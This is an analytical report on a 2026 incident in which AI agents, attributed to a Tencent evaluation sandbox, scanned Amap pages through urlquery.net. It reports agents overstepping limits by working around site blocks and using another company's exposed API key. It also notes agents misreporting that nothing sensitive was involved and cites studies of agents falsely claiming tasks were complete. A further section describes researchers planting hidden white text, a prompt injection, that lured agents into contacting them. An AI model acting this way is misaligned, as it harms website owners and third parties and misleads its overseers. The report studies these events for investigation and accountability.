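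In a post of 26 September signed H-J (2026), *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, Howard-Jones used Transluce's data to examine more than 16,500 scans of a United Nations trade statistics service. Howard-Jones, who co-wrote the Tencent investigation, therefore already knew what an agent working through urlquery.net looked like.

### The discovery at the hackathon

On 3 October a group of researchers, most of them strangers, joined an online-safety project at AI Swarm Dynamics, a hackathon (a short event at which teams build software) organised by AI Digest and Grove Research. According to FintecDaily, the team wanted to build tools for analysing the Hugging Face incident, and one member already had software for processing urlquery.net's records.

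That evening they counted how often each website appeared in the records and found that Amap was the most scanned site of 4 October. The records use UTC, so the evening of 3 October in North America is dated 4 October.

A simple count of Amap pages submitted to urlquery.net worked because people hardly ever submit them. But the count could not show that the visitors were AI agents, since an ordinary program for copying websites can also produce a burst of requests. The researchers judged that the visitors were agents because they kept changing their methods for the same place.

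Earlier cases made OpenAI the obvious suspect. However, on 25 September it had disclosed a pause in most tool use by its most capable models, and the Amap scans began three days later. Perez and colleagues mention this timing at the top of their findings, but it is only weak evidence that the agents were not OpenAI's, because the pause did not cover its weaker models.

The team was examining a service that agents were known to use, with software that already worked, and would probably have noticed any fleet of this size there. 钛媒体 calls the discovery pure chance, which is true in the sense that nobody was looking for Tencent or Amap.

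The agents made 238 scans of Amap places between 28 September and 3 October. All of these scans were public, but there is no record of anyone remarking on them until the number jumped on 4 October.

### From the scans to the servers

A scan record mostly describes what urlquery.net's own browser did. When that browser requested a page from Amap, the request came from urlquery.net's server, so even Amap could not have told from that request who had asked for the scan. The researchers needed evidence of something the agents had done from their own machines.

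The records listed the addresses to which the agents' programs had sent their results. Some of these were temporary inboxes that anyone with the address could open. Each inbox showed what it had received and the IP address used to create it. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and public registers list the company that holds each block of them. The IP addresses used to create the inboxes belonged to Tencent Cloud in Hong Kong.

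The team published its preliminary report at the hackathon the next day, with evidence up to 00:45 UTC on 5 October. The team called the agents a "fleet" because it had found many of them working in parallel with no sign that they were communicating.

The researchers published while the agents were still running, which let them watch what happened next but made later evidence harder to interpret. At 03:33 UTC on 5 October, an outsider posted a note in one of the agents' inboxes, citing the report and telling the operator to change its infrastructure. The scans stopped 38 minutes later, possibly in response. When they resumed that afternoon, the agents' programs used the same inbox again, and new inboxes appeared only after that one had reached its limit. Perez and colleagues concluded that the agents had created new inboxes because of the limit, not the note.

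The note also shows that anyone could write to these inboxes once their addresses were public, so what arrived after 4 October did not necessarily come from the agents. The record of who had created each inbox was much harder to tamper with.

### The inboxes created from Tencent Cloud

In the preliminary report, 14 of the 15 Amap inboxes the team could read had been created from Tencent Cloud. As of 5 October, all 17 inboxes the researchers could check had been created from there. The two counts may cover slightly different sets. The 17 could be the 14 Amap inboxes, two from an unrelated task on 30 September and a new one from 5 October, but this is a guess. The exception among the first 15 might be an inbox that a program created from urlquery.net's browser, in which case it would show the scanner's address.

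This is strong evidence that the agents' traffic left from Tencent Cloud. An IP address is hard to fake when creating an inbox, because the service sends its reply to that address. Four more inboxes were created from Tencent Cloud early on 6 October.

It is much weaker evidence that Tencent was the operator, because any Tencent Cloud customer could run agents there, or rent a server in Hong Kong just to pass on traffic from somewhere else. Finding 17 inboxes instead of one makes it unlikely that the first match was a fluke, but a single customer could have created all of them.

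H-J had faced the same difficulty with the United Nations scans, where the addresses belonged to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Agents had used 54 Azure addresses for edits and searches related to the statistics service, and edits on the German wiki had also come from 45 of those addresses. OpenAI had already confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own, so the overlap pointed to OpenAI as the Azure customer. But the Swarmchasers had no earlier, confirmed Tencent case to compare with the new addresses.

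### The proxy label "hysandbox-ats"

Requests that the agents' code sent directly from the sandbox carried the label "hysandbox-ats". A proxy often adds its name to the requests it forwards so that administrators can trace their route. FintecDaily explains that the label was a custom name for a proxy running Apache Traffic Server (ATS), a widely used program, so someone had chosen the "hysandbox" part.

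The label is stronger evidence than the IP addresses that the direct requests came from one operation, because unrelated Tencent Cloud customers would be unlikely to give their proxies the same unusual name. It also connects the Amap work with other tasks, since requests to two inboxes from 30 September, which agents had used for an unrelated statistics website, also carried it. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 reports in *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* that the researchers saw agents working on different tasks from the same sandbox on at least six days. That fits a general test environment better than a program built to copy Amap.

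The label "hysandbox" does not by itself show that the agents were Tencent's, because an operator can give a proxy any name and a sender can add a false label to a request. A hoax seems unlikely, since the hoaxer would have had to rent servers from Tencent, choose a suitable label and keep up the pretence for days before anyone was investigating. But the label could also belong to another company or product with the initials HY.

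### The certificate for a matching domain

On 18 August, about six weeks before the first Amap scan, Tencent obtained a wildcard certificate, covering any number of addresses ending in "hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com". A website uses a certificate to prove to a browser that it controls its address. The organisations that issue certificates normally record them in public logs, which is presumably how the researchers found this one.

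The certificate is the best technical evidence because it connects the unusual name in the agents' requests with Tencent itself. A customer renting a server does not normally receive a certificate for one of Tencent's own domains. The date also fits, since Tencent was apparently setting up something called hysandbox shortly before agents began appearing from behind a proxy with that name.

The technical evidence does not rule out that the agents belonged to a Tencent customer. Cloud companies rent out ready-made sandboxes in which customers can run agents. If hysandbox were such a product, a customer's agents would have used Tencent's sandbox and carried its label, even though Tencent had nothing to do with their task.

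The researchers became more cautious about linking the sandbox to Hunyuan. In the preliminary report, Perez and colleagues wrote that the fleet was "likely from Tencent Hy". Eicher and colleagues later wrote only that the sandbox was "consistent with Tencent Hunyuan's infrastructure". The second wording is better because it leaves open which team was using the sandbox and which models were running in it. Perez and colleagues also found that the agents' code resembled that of Tencent's Hy4 model, but anyone with access to a model can run it, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who operated the agents.

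### Dates that ran ahead of UTC

The agents labeled some of their scans, and some of the labels included a date. Late in the day by UTC, the labels already showed the next day's date. Perez and colleagues took this to mean that the agents used China's time, in which a new day begins at 16:00 UTC.

This is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. Other places, including Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia, keep the same time as China. An early date change also indicates the time zone only roughly, unless there are labels from just before and just after the change. Eicher and colleagues therefore refer to "an East Asian timezone". The date might have come from the server's clock or from the operator's instructions to the model, and either could reflect a setting that nobody had thought about.

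Even if the dates certainly matched Chinese time, they would add little to the evidence from the IP addresses, because the servers were in Hong Kong and many of Tencent Cloud's customers are Chinese. The dates do, however, make it less likely that an American company was using the servers, since its agents would probably have used the date in an American time zone or in UTC.

### Other clues, and how they fit together

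钛媒体 reports that the Swarmchasers saw a possible connection with Hy-LifeSearch, an internal Tencent benchmark for search. Tencent listed it in the documentation for the Hy4 preview at the end of August but has not published its contents. The name suggests questions about everyday life, and questions about the entrances of zoos and parks would fit. But other Chinese companies also have reasons to test this ability, so the connection is little more than a good guess without the benchmark's questions.

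An agent also told the researchers on 7 October that it was running in a Tencent sandbox called hysandbox. The preliminary report, which included that name, had been public for three days by then, and the researchers had reason to think some agents had read it. The agent may have known the name from its own environment, but it could also have learned it from the researchers.

These clues are not fully independent. The IP addresses and the proxy label come from the same traffic, and the dates may just reflect where the servers were. Together, the clues are still strong evidence that the agents were using Tencent's own sandbox, because otherwise an unrelated operator on Tencent Cloud would have had to choose, by chance, a name that Tencent had recently registered. The evidence about who set the task is weaker.

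### What was still inference on 14 October

The person close to Tencent identified the sandbox's user, telling the Swarmchasers that a Tencent evaluation team had run the agents. Readers of the full report could not check this account, so FintecDaily's caution on 15 October about who operated the agents was justified, even though a Tencent evaluation was already the most likely explanation.

Tencent's post of 16 October, which The Straits Times carried in a Reuters report the same day, settled the main question and left some smaller ones open:

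| Claim | Basis on 14 October | After Tencent's post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents ran on Tencent Cloud | IP addresses of the inboxes' creators | Not disputed |
| The sandbox was Tencent's own | Proxy label and matching certificate | Not addressed, but now very likely |
| Tencent ran the agents | Anonymous source, with support from the technical evidence | Confirmed |
| The purpose was an evaluation | Anonymous source and the form of the questions | Confirmed |
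| The sandbox belonged to the Hunyuan unit | The prefix "hy" | Still unclear |
| All the scans in the published totals came from these agents | Similar places, methods and labels | Not addressed |

The IP addresses are the most reliable part of the evidence, which is another reason to treat "Tencent Cloud" in 韦's version of the denial as a mistake for "Hunyuan".

The last row concerns individual scans. Only some of the agents' programs used an inbox that the researchers could trace. The researchers attributed other scans to the fleet because they resembled the traced ones. This assumption is safe for the total, because almost nobody had scanned Amap places before, but less safe for a single scan. For example, a curious reader of the preliminary report could have run the unlabelled Shanghai Museum scan.

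### What this method would miss

The Swarmchasers could study the agents only because the agents used a scanner that publishes its records. If the agents had used only page readers or a remote browser service, the traces would have stayed in the private logs of the companies that run those tools. Amap would still have seen unusual requests, but many would have appeared to come from those companies.

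urlquery.net does not show everything that passes through it, either. Cable and colleagues point out that they could not rule out successful attacks in private scans or by other routes. Public records also expire, so an investigator who starts a few months late may find nothing. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, ran into a related problem when they spent 48 hours tracing suspected OpenAI agents from public data. Some of the agents' methods had left records that were erased or inaccessible, and the team could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

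Counting scans by website is also better at finding large, concentrated activity. The Tencent agents stood out because they submitted the same rarely scanned site more than a thousand times in a day. An evaluation with the same number of questions spread over 200 websites might never have reached the top of the list. The same is true of agents targeting a site that people often scan for ordinary security reasons.

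Finding agents is also easier than identifying their operator. The researchers could identify Tencent partly because someone there had given a proxy a distinctive name and used the same name for a domain. If the name had been generic, they would have had only Tencent Cloud addresses and an approximate time zone, much like the evidence from the September finds, which nobody could connect to a company.

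The public cases are therefore a poor guide to which companies have this problem most often. A company is more likely to appear in them if its agents use public scanners and its servers have recognisable names than if its agents do the same things through private services. If Tencent's promised network controls block urlquery.net but leave other intermediaries open, its agents might keep looking for ways round a website's protections, and outsiders would no longer be able to see them do it.

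## What happened when outsiders wrote to the agents?

While the agents were still running, the Swarmchasers hid an offer of help in their preliminary report and received about ten requests. The researchers used the channel to ask agents about their task, operator and sandbox. A New York Times reporter also used it. The agents' replies were polite but contained little the researchers did not already know.

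### The inbox message and the hidden offer

Some time after publishing the preliminary report on 4 October, the researchers noticed a new message in one of the agents' temporary inboxes. 钛媒体 describes it as a code comment that used the word "fleet", the researchers' name for the agents. Eicher and colleagues took it as a sign that agents had become aware of the report, though according to 钛媒体 they could not be sure who had written the message.

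The message is weak evidence on its own, because an outsider had already written to one of these inboxes on 5 October and "fleet" is a common word among engineers for a group of machines. But the idea was plausible, because an agent searching the web for Amap's entrance figures could easily come across a page about other agents looking for the same thing.

The researchers then added hidden text to the preliminary report. FintecDaily describes it as white lettering placed outside the visible part of the page. An agent often receives a web page as plain text, without colours or positions, so a hidden line looks like any other. The text advertised a service that took agents' requests for web data and promised to forward them to an agent that could operate a computer. 钛媒体 adds that the service was supposedly free and could get data from Amap. The Swarmchasers actually ran it themselves, together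 with a Claude agent. FintecDaily reports that they thought the idea was far-fetched and were surprised when it worked.

The agents wrote to the researchers first, but only after reading an advertisement aimed at them. Some press accounts make it sound as though the agents did so unprompted. 岳 writes that they even turned to the researchers for help, and 中央社 writes that they started a dialogue with the team on their own initiative, although it also describes the hidden text. The advertisement described the service as another AI agent, so the agents had no particular reason to think they were asking people for help. Some of the answers they received may have come from Claude, since Eicher and colleagues label their side of the published conversation only as "us".

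### When the requests arrived

FintecDaily reports that ten requests were waiting the morning after the researchers added the text, and 中央社 also reports that about ten messages arrived the next day. 钛媒体 instead says that the first request came on the third night. It also dates the discovery of the "fleet" message to two days after the preliminary report, which would be about 6 October.

The first message in the published conversation is a question from the researchers at 22:21 UTC on 7 October. The agents had to write first, so at least one request had arrived by then. That is consistent with the researchers having added the hidden text on 6 October, which would make the "next morning" 7 October.

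The third night also fits if 钛媒体 was counting from the preliminary report, but not if it was counting from when the researchers added the text, because the third night after 6 October came after this conversation had ended. Most likely, therefore, the researchers added the text on 6 October and the requests arrived overnight. This could be wrong by a day, because the team was spread over several countries and it is unclear whose morning the articles refer to.

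Ten requests may have come from fewer than ten agents, since one agent could write several times. We also can't judge how tempting the offer was without knowing how many agents read the page. The busiest day, 4 October, was already over, so relatively few agents may have been left to see it.

According to 钛媒体, the requests were very similar. They were for entrance data about particular places on Amap, including Chengdu Zoo and World Park in Beijing. Other runs had already obtained the shares for those two places on 4 and 5 October.

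These similarities are the main reason to think the requests came from Tencent's agents. Other AI tools could have read the hidden text, for example when somebody asked an assistant to summarise the report, but they would have had little reason to request the entrance figures for a zoo in Chengdu. However, a prankster who looked at the page's source code could have imitated the agents. The service's logs would be a better test, because a request sent from Tencent Cloud with the sandbox's proxy label would be very hard to explain as a prank.

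### The conversation of 7 October

Eicher and colleagues published parts of one conversation, held in Chinese, with an English translation. At 22:21 UTC they asked the agent which model it was, whether it was communicating with other agents, and if so, where.

The agent replied just under seven minutes later. It wrote that it was an automated research agent and that its operator was checking a public data point, the number of entrance labels Amap shows for a scenic spot. It added that the number would only be used to answer a factual question and that nothing sensitive was involved. It did not answer either of the researchers' questions.

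The researchers replied after 82 minutes, at 23:50. They thanked the agent, responded to three points it was trying to verify, and asked whether it would describe the environment in which it was running. Among other things, they requested the output of two standard commands, one that identifies the operating system and one that lists the programs running on the machine. They asked the agent to remove anything confidential, such as keys and passwords.

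The agent answered at 23:57, again in just under seven minutes. It wrote that the results matched completely, with six labels and raw data that agreed with what it had found through an independent channel, and that its task was complete. It described its environment as a restricted cloud sandbox, "Tencent hysandbox", with no direct connection to the public internet. It said traffic left through a "man-in-the-middle" proxy, which can decrypt and inspect what passes through it. It declined, for security reasons, to give details of running processes, routes or network configuration. It thanked the researchers again for their help, and the published conversation ends there.

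The agent named the sandbox but would not list its programs. This was odd, because the name points to Tencent far more clearly than a list of programs probably would have. The agent may have kept system details private out of general habit, without considering which details would identify its operator. It may also have seen no harm in giving a name that the preliminary report had already published.

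It is also odd that the agent needed help if it already had the number. It may have found the number during the 82 minutes, or had it from the start and been looking for a second source. Either way, it was still running to collect the answer, so Tencent had apparently allowed at least an hour and a half for the label-counting task.

凤凰网科技 reports that the traffic went through a "middleman agent", which sounds like another AI agent. This is probably a translation error. The Chinese word 代理 can mean either "proxy" or "agent", and here it meant the proxy.

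### The other replies, and the New York Times exchange

The agents' politeness attracted a lot of attention. The title of a 钛媒体 article praises their social graces, and Udinmwen (2026) took the headline *‘Thanks again for your help!’* from an agent's closing words on 7 October. FintecDaily reports that some agents, after getting their data, answered a few questions about their environment and thanked the researchers again. Developers train models to be polite, so the agents' courtesy is very weak evidence of what they would or would not do to finish a task.

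Most of the agents refused to run system commands or describe their environment in detail, usually citing security. According to 钛媒体, they would confirm at most that they were in a restricted Tencent Cloud sandbox and reached the internet through a proxy.

The agents disagreed about whether they were in a test. At least one thought it was in an evaluation sandbox or a benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing models. Others denied this or thought they were answering a user's question. Several also called themselves Claude, but the researchers considered this claim unreliable.

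One agent told the researchers that it was a single session, not the fleet they were investigating. The New York Times reporter received a very similar answer, according to 中央社, citing the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao. The reporter had used the same channel to ask about the agents' task and motives. About an hour later, a reply came in Chinese, in which the writer said it was a single AI assistant, not "a group of coordinated AI agents".

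These may be two versions of one message. The reporter's quotation had probably been translated from Chinese into English and back before 中央社 printed it, which could explain the different wording. The date of the exchange is also unclear, but it must have been before the agents went quiet on 8 October, and so about a week before the full report.

The denials do not contradict the researchers. An agent in a fleet, as the Swarmchasers use the word, would see only its own task, so it could not know whether it belonged to a fleet. It could truthfully call itself a single session while a dozen others were running at the same time.

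### How far to believe the agents

A language model has no special access to facts about its own situation. An agent can notice some things, such as a failed connection, but it may know others only from reading a web page or its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the task begins. If it has neither noticed nor read something, it can still guess confidently, and the person asking sees no difference between that guess and an informed answer.

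Other records make it possible to check some of the agents' statements:

| What agents wrote | What it can be checked against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They were in a restricted Tencent sandbox behind a proxy | The proxy label, the certificate and the origin of the inboxes | Agrees, but the preliminary report had already named the sandbox |
| They were in a test | Tencent's post of 16 October | Correct |
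| They were just answering a user's question | Tencent's post of 16 October | Wrong or incomplete |
| Nothing sensitive was involved | Scan reports containing exposed API credentials | Wrong for some runs, unknown for the runs that wrote this |
| They were single sessions, not a coordinated group | The search for signs of coordination | No conflict |
| The task was complete | Tencent's unpublished results | Not checked |

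The description of the sandbox is probably accurate. An agent can discover that it has no direct internet connection by trying to connect. The remark about a man-in-the-middle proxy also fits the proxy label, because a proxy must decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a label to it.

Tencent confirmed that the agents were part of an evaluation, The Straits Times reported, so the agents that thought they were in a test were right. However, they could have guessed this, because a question with one exact answer about the gates of a park looks a lot like an exam question. The format may have misled the agents that thought they were helping a user, since evaluators often present a question as though a user had asked it.

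The statement that nothing sensitive was involved may be the most informative, because it could reveal something about Tencent's instructions. According to 钛媒体, the agents repeatedly insisted that they were only verifying a public data point. The researchers suspected that this wording came from the system prompt and asked Tencent whether it did. Tencent did not answer in its public post. If the prompt did limit the agents to public data, then in the runs that used another company's exposed key, the agents either broke that rule or took "public" to include anything they could find online.

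A simpler explanation, though, is that a model could easily add such a reassurance without being told to. The agents were asking a stranger for a favour, and a request is more likely to succeed if it sounds harmless. Repeated use of the same wording makes a shared prompt more likely, but a model also tends to produce similar wording across separate runs.

The agent's account of its question is also hard to check. 观察者网 lists counting a scenic spot's entrances among the agents' tasks, which seems to support what the agent wrote on 7 October, but it was summarising the Swarmchasers' report and may have taken this example from the conversation. Most of the known questions were about the share of people going to each entrance, so the agent could also have been counting the labels as one step towards such an answer.

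Agents' claims to have finished a task deserve particular caution. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of AI agents in realistic settings, describes several cases in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The agent of 7 October gave a specific number, which the researchers could compare with the data they had sent, but they could not see the independent channel that supposedly confirmed it.

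### Why the hidden text worked

The hidden offer exploited a weakness known as prompt injection, in which a model acts on text that it was only supposed to read. A model receives both its operator's instructions and the contents of a web page as text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, but models don't always do so, and may treat a sentence on a page as an order. An attacker can put such a sentence in a page, an email or a document and wait for an agent to open it.

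The Swarmchasers' hidden text was a mild example because it offered the agents something they were already looking for. Attackers usually want an agent to do something its user would object to, such as sending them private files. A person who was stuck might also try a free service that a web page recommended. Most of the agents then refused to run the researchers' commands. They seem to have been much more careful about requests unrelated to their task than about an offer that would help them finish it.

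Even this mild version created risks for Tencent. Its agents told a stranger what they were working on and where they were running. The stranger could have sent back false figures, which an agent without a second source might have submitted as its answer. Someone malicious could also have sent a program and claimed it would fetch the data. The agents routinely wrote and ran code, so some might have run it, although the sandbox should have limited the damage.

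Tencent's promised network controls would only partly help. They could stop agents from writing to an unapproved service, but any page the agents can read may still contain hidden text.

### The ethics of contacting the agents

Eicher and colleagues' report includes considerations for dealing with rogue agents in future and an appendix on consulting AI models. The conversation of 7 October shows some of the limits they kept to in practice. They made their questions about the environment optional and asked the agent not to share secrets. They later disclosed the hidden text and who had really been running the service.

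The investigators did deceive the agents. It is an open question whether deceiving a language model can wrong it, and the deception was fairly slight. The service existed and supplied data at least once. The offer also appeared inside a report about an investigation of the agents, so an agent that read the whole page had a good chance of working out who was behind it. The agent that mentioned "the fleet you are investigating" evidently knew it was dealing with investigators.

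A more practical worry is that this kind of deception could make honest contact harder. A website owner might one day want to leave a message asking agents that are overloading the site to stop, or offering them an approved way to get the data. If developers respond to decoys by training agents to ignore all such messages, the agents will ignore honest ones too. But agents that trust any text they find are dangerous, so developers have good reason to fix that whatever the Swarmchasers do.

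Supplying the data is harder to defend. Amap had been blocking automated visitors, and the researchers gave one of them the data it was looking for. The agent referred to raw data, which suggests that the researchers sent more than a number read off the screen. Their service in effect became another intermediary between the agents and Amap, like the page readers. Supplying the data may also have affected Tencent's results, if the evaluation credited a model for an answer that outsiders had helped it confirm.

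Giving an agent its answer probably did very little harm, since the data concerned the entrances of one scenic spot and was public. It may have spared Amap some further attempts. If this was an evaluation and not training, as Tencent maintains, the success would not have taught the model to seek help from strangers again. But the researchers could not be sure of that on 7 October, before Tencent had said anything publicly.

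The request to run system commands raises the most serious objection. The sandbox belonged to somebody else, most likely Tencent, and the researchers had no permission to examine it. If the agent had complied, they would have used it to extract internal information from a company's computer. They asked for fairly harmless information and told the agent to leave out credentials. But a security team would not normally welcome a stranger doing this, and someone with worse intentions could begin the same way.

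The researchers could argue that knowing who was running the agents was in the public interest, that nobody seemed to be supervising the agents, and that the agents were the only source within reach. The last argument is the weakest, because the researchers could have contacted Tencent, which they had suspected since 4 October. They published without warning the company. A warning might have ended the activity sooner, but it would also have ended any chance of talking to the agents. The researchers therefore had an interest in the agents continuing to run, even if this did not influence their decision.

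The press has published little open criticism of any of this. 钛媒体 calls the hidden text "phishing" and the inbox a trap, and according to the summary of Udinmwen's article, the researchers "misled" the agents, but these are descriptions more than objections. Most coverage treated the exchange as a curiosity.

The agent that answered the New York Times was not a spokesperson for Tencent. It had no authority to describe its operator's motives and probably had no information about them. Journalists can use its reply as an example of how such an agent responds, but not as a statement from a source in the usual sense.

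### Was this the first contact of its kind?

Eicher and colleagues write that, as far as they know, this was the first time an outside party had communicated with a running rogue agent fleet. Taken literally, the claim is almost true by definition, because they introduced the word "fleet" to distinguish these agents from the coordinated swarms in earlier incidents.

The claim also seems to hold for swarms. OpenAI's agents were active on the German wiki for about six weeks, according to TechSpot, and outside researchers discovered this only months later, in late August. The researchers reconstructed around 18,000 posts, but they were reading an archive and could not write to the agents. The earlier investigations of urlquery.net also relied mainly on records of past activity.

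An unidentified outsider had written to Tencent's agents about two days before the Swarmchasers, leaving a note in an inbox on 5 October. The note was addressed to the operator, and there is no sign that anyone answered it. The agents did reply to the Swarmchasers, on 7 October.

Some press reports overstate the claim. FintecDaily describes the exchange as the first two-way communication between humans and AI agents running in the wild, and 中央社 describes it as the first between humans and running rogue agents. Neither limits the claim to outsiders or to groups of agents. An operator who notices that an agent has overstepped its task and tells it to stop is also communicating with a running rogue agent, and this must have happened many times before October 2026.

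Even the narrower claim applies only to publicly known cases. The owner of a small website could have replied to a strange post without realising an agent had written it. A company that finds somebody else's agents on its systems might also question them and never publish the answers.

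## Which AI models were driving the agents?

Nobody has publicly named the models. Tencent said only that they were third-party models and not Hunyuan. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, Anthropic's model. The Swarmchasers thought these agents were probably mistaken, because their code looked more like the work of two Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 and Zhipu's GLM. The agents may have run on more than one model, since Tencent described an evaluation of models in the plural.

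### The agents that called themselves Claude

The agents labelled many of their scans on urlquery.net, probably to find the results again, and some of the labels contained the word "claude". Perez and colleagues counted 211 scans with such a label. The earliest was from 23:36 UTC on 30 September, and 202 were from 4 October, when they made up about 11% of the day's scans. Some agents also gave the name Claude in messages to the Swarmchasers, and a few added that they were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

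钛媒体 gives a higher figure of 19%, but this is a share of the labels, and many scans probably had no label at all.

The 211 scans amount to fewer than 211 separate claims to be Claude. The agents averaged eight or nine scans per place on 4 October, so about two dozen runs could have produced all 202 of that day's labels. An agent that reused another agent's published program could also have copied its label.

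The labels are still better evidence than the messages in one respect. They began four days before the preliminary report, so the agents cannot have got the name Claude from it. The messages came after the report, so the agents that sent them could have read in it that other agents were calling themselves Claude.

### How the Swarmchasers tested the claim

Eicher and colleagues found that Claude puts its name in a label once it has said its name in the conversation. If other models do the same, which seems likely, a "claude" label shows that the model had called itself Claude but doesn't establish that it was Claude. A real Claude agent that never mentioned its name might also leave no label, so the absence of the name from most scans does not rule Claude out.

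The Swarmchasers also examined which models call themselves Claude. 钛媒体 reports that some models from other developers do, so an agent that claimed to be Claude could have been running on another model, and they needed other evidence to tell whether it was.

That evidence was the agents' code, which, according to Perez and colleagues, matched Hy4 and GLM but not Claude. They concluded that the fleet was "almost certainly not Claude". Ten days later, Eicher and colleagues wrote only that the agents were "likely mistaken". The weaker wording is easier to defend because a comparison of style always produces a nearest match, even if the true model is not among those compared. The comparison also describes the fleet as a whole, so a minority of Claude runs could be hard to spot.

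*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that language models were good at identifying output from their own family and worse with other families, although they recognised GPT and Claude more easily than most. In one set of results, Claude models scored 0.42 at identifying Claude, 0.03 at identifying Llama and zero at identifying DeepSeek. The Swarmchasers had a different task, comparing code from real runs, and the models tested in the paper are now a generation or more old. But if Claude's style is unusually recognisable, the finding that the agents weren't using Claude is more reliable than the finding that they were using Hy4 or GLM.

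FintecDaily reported that the comparison showed a style closer to Hunyuan and GLM. This agrees with the preliminary report, except that Perez and colleagues named a specific Hunyuan model, Hy4. FintecDaily went further than the researchers, writing that the AI had actively lied about its identity. The labels don't fit that reading well. To lie, an agent has to know that it is not Claude, and it usually has somebody to deceive. The agents began writing "claude" on their scans before anyone is known to have been watching them, and the name didn't obviously help them get data out of Amap.

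### Why a model may give another model's name

A model has no special access to some facts about itself, including its name. Developers usually train a model to give the right name, and many products also state the name in the system prompt. If neither influence is strong enough, the model may give a name it has seen other AI systems use.

Names such as ChatGPT and Claude are common in training data. The web has many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself by one of these names, and developers often train models on answers that other models wrote. A model that learns to sound like an assistant from this material can also learn to use one of those names for itself.

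*Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models and found that 11 of them (27%) named the wrong company as their developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, and some named more than one company. The models that named Anthropic came from the Allen Institute for AI, ByteDance, Mistral and Prime Intellect, so the error is not limited to Chinese developers or to small ones. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial conversations to make models misstate their identity, and most of the false answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

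Both studies tested models under pressure. *Just Ask* tried to extract hidden system prompts, and the 11 models may not have given the wrong name every time. The percentages therefore do not measure how often a model would write "claude" on a scan without being asked.

Other experiments suggest that the strongest models rarely get their family wrong. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily confused about whether they were Claude. It found only four confusions in 320 trials of four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they thought they were. They named the right family but could not identify their tier or version.

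These results cover mostly American models, and neither study tested Hy4 or GLM. A model's habit of giving the wrong name can also disappear from one version to the next. Many people had reported that Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduced itself as Claude. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* ("Kimi no longer introduces itself as Claude", 2026) covered two researchers' investigation of those reports. So knowing that a developer's older model used the wrong name would not be enough to identify the model in Tencent's test.

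According to 钛媒体, the Swarmchasers also considered a simpler explanation, that the agent framework (the software that connects a model to its tools) may have identified the model as Claude Code in its instructions. Developers can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, and GLM, for example, would then receive instructions saying that it was Anthropic's coding agent. A model that repeated this would be following its instructions correctly.

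This explanation fits the agents that mentioned Claude Code as well as Claude. It would also fit the small share of labelled scans if only some runs used that framework or if the name rarely came up. But a model could also have learned the words "Claude Code" in training, and Tencent has not described the framework it used.

### What a wrong name says about distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one reason a model might call itself by the stronger model's name. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. In February, according to Caixin Global (2026), Anthropic accused companies including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of generating more than 16 million outputs from Claude to train their own models.

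That accusation predates Tencent's test by seven months and has no known connection with it. The labels would not establish one, because a model can call itself Claude without its developer ever having collected outputs from Claude. It can pick up the name from public web pages or from its framework's instructions. If the agents were in fact running on Claude, the labels would be correct.

### Which of the claims can be true together

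Tencent's denial and the agents' own claims do not contradict each other, because Claude is a third-party model from Tencent's point of view. Both conflict to some degree with the comparison of code:

| Claim | Fits Tencent's denial? | Fits the comparison of code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents ran on Claude | Yes | No |
| They ran on GLM | Yes | Yes |
| They ran on Hy4 | No | Yes |
| They ran in the Claude Code framework | Yes | Yes, with a model other than Claude |
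| They ran on several third-party models | Yes | Yes, if most of the code came from models that write like Hy4 or GLM |

GLM is the only named model that fits both. Tencent also had some reason to be interested in it. 第一财经's *腾讯：Buddy全系产品内置模型已支持GLM–5.2* (2026) reported in June that Tencent's Buddy products supported GLM-5.2, though this does not show that GLM was in the test. I think GLM is the best guess, but only a guess, because the comparison could not distinguish it from Hy4.

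Tencent's denial may be wrong, but the match with Hy4 is not enough to show that, because a resemblance in style has other possible explanations. The two models may just happen to write similar code. Hy4 is also an open-weight model (Willison, 2026), so outside developers can download and adapt it. A model another company built on Hy4 would write much like Hy4, and Tencent could still reasonably call it third-party. 凤凰网科技 reports the denial as referring to models built by third-party developers, which would cover such a case.

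### Why the models' identity matters

If the agents ran on another company's model, that company, the Tencent team that built the test, or both could be responsible. The developer shaped the model's tendency to keep looking for a way round a block. Tencent chose the questions, instructions and tools, and which websites the sandbox could reach. Other customers may see the same tendency, and the developer can correct it only if it learns that its model was involved.

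钛媒体 argues that evaluators can control only the sandbox and its exits, not the model, and concludes that whether the model's character is good or bad matters most. That conclusion does not follow, because an evaluator that cannot change a model's character has more reason to limit what the model can reach. The article also acknowledges that Tencent had not properly closed the exit, and cites Willison's advice that every laboratory running agents online should review what its sandboxes can connect to.

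Anthropic's own incidents are an example of shared responsibility. According to 钛媒体, the harm was possible because an outside partner had built supposedly offline tests that were connected to the internet. Anthropic also examined Claude's part and found that the model tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and would take harmful actions to finish a task. Claude still did so after Anthropic changed the instructions.

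Tencent gave its agents web access on purpose, but poor sandbox controls and a model's use of another company's key would still be separate failures, and neither would excuse the other.

Which model the agents used also affects who could have noticed the problem. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor the requests it receives. If Tencent had downloaded an open-weight model and run it itself, the model's developer would probably not have seen the requests. If the model was Hunyuan, Tencent was both developer and evaluator, and no outside company shares the responsibility.

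Tencent may already have better evidence on how to divide responsibility. If it gave several models the same questions, tools and instructions, it can compare what they did when Amap blocked them. If every model tried to work around the block, that would suggest a problem with the test setup or a weakness common to current models. If some models stopped and reported that they could not get the figure, the developers of the others would bear more responsibility.

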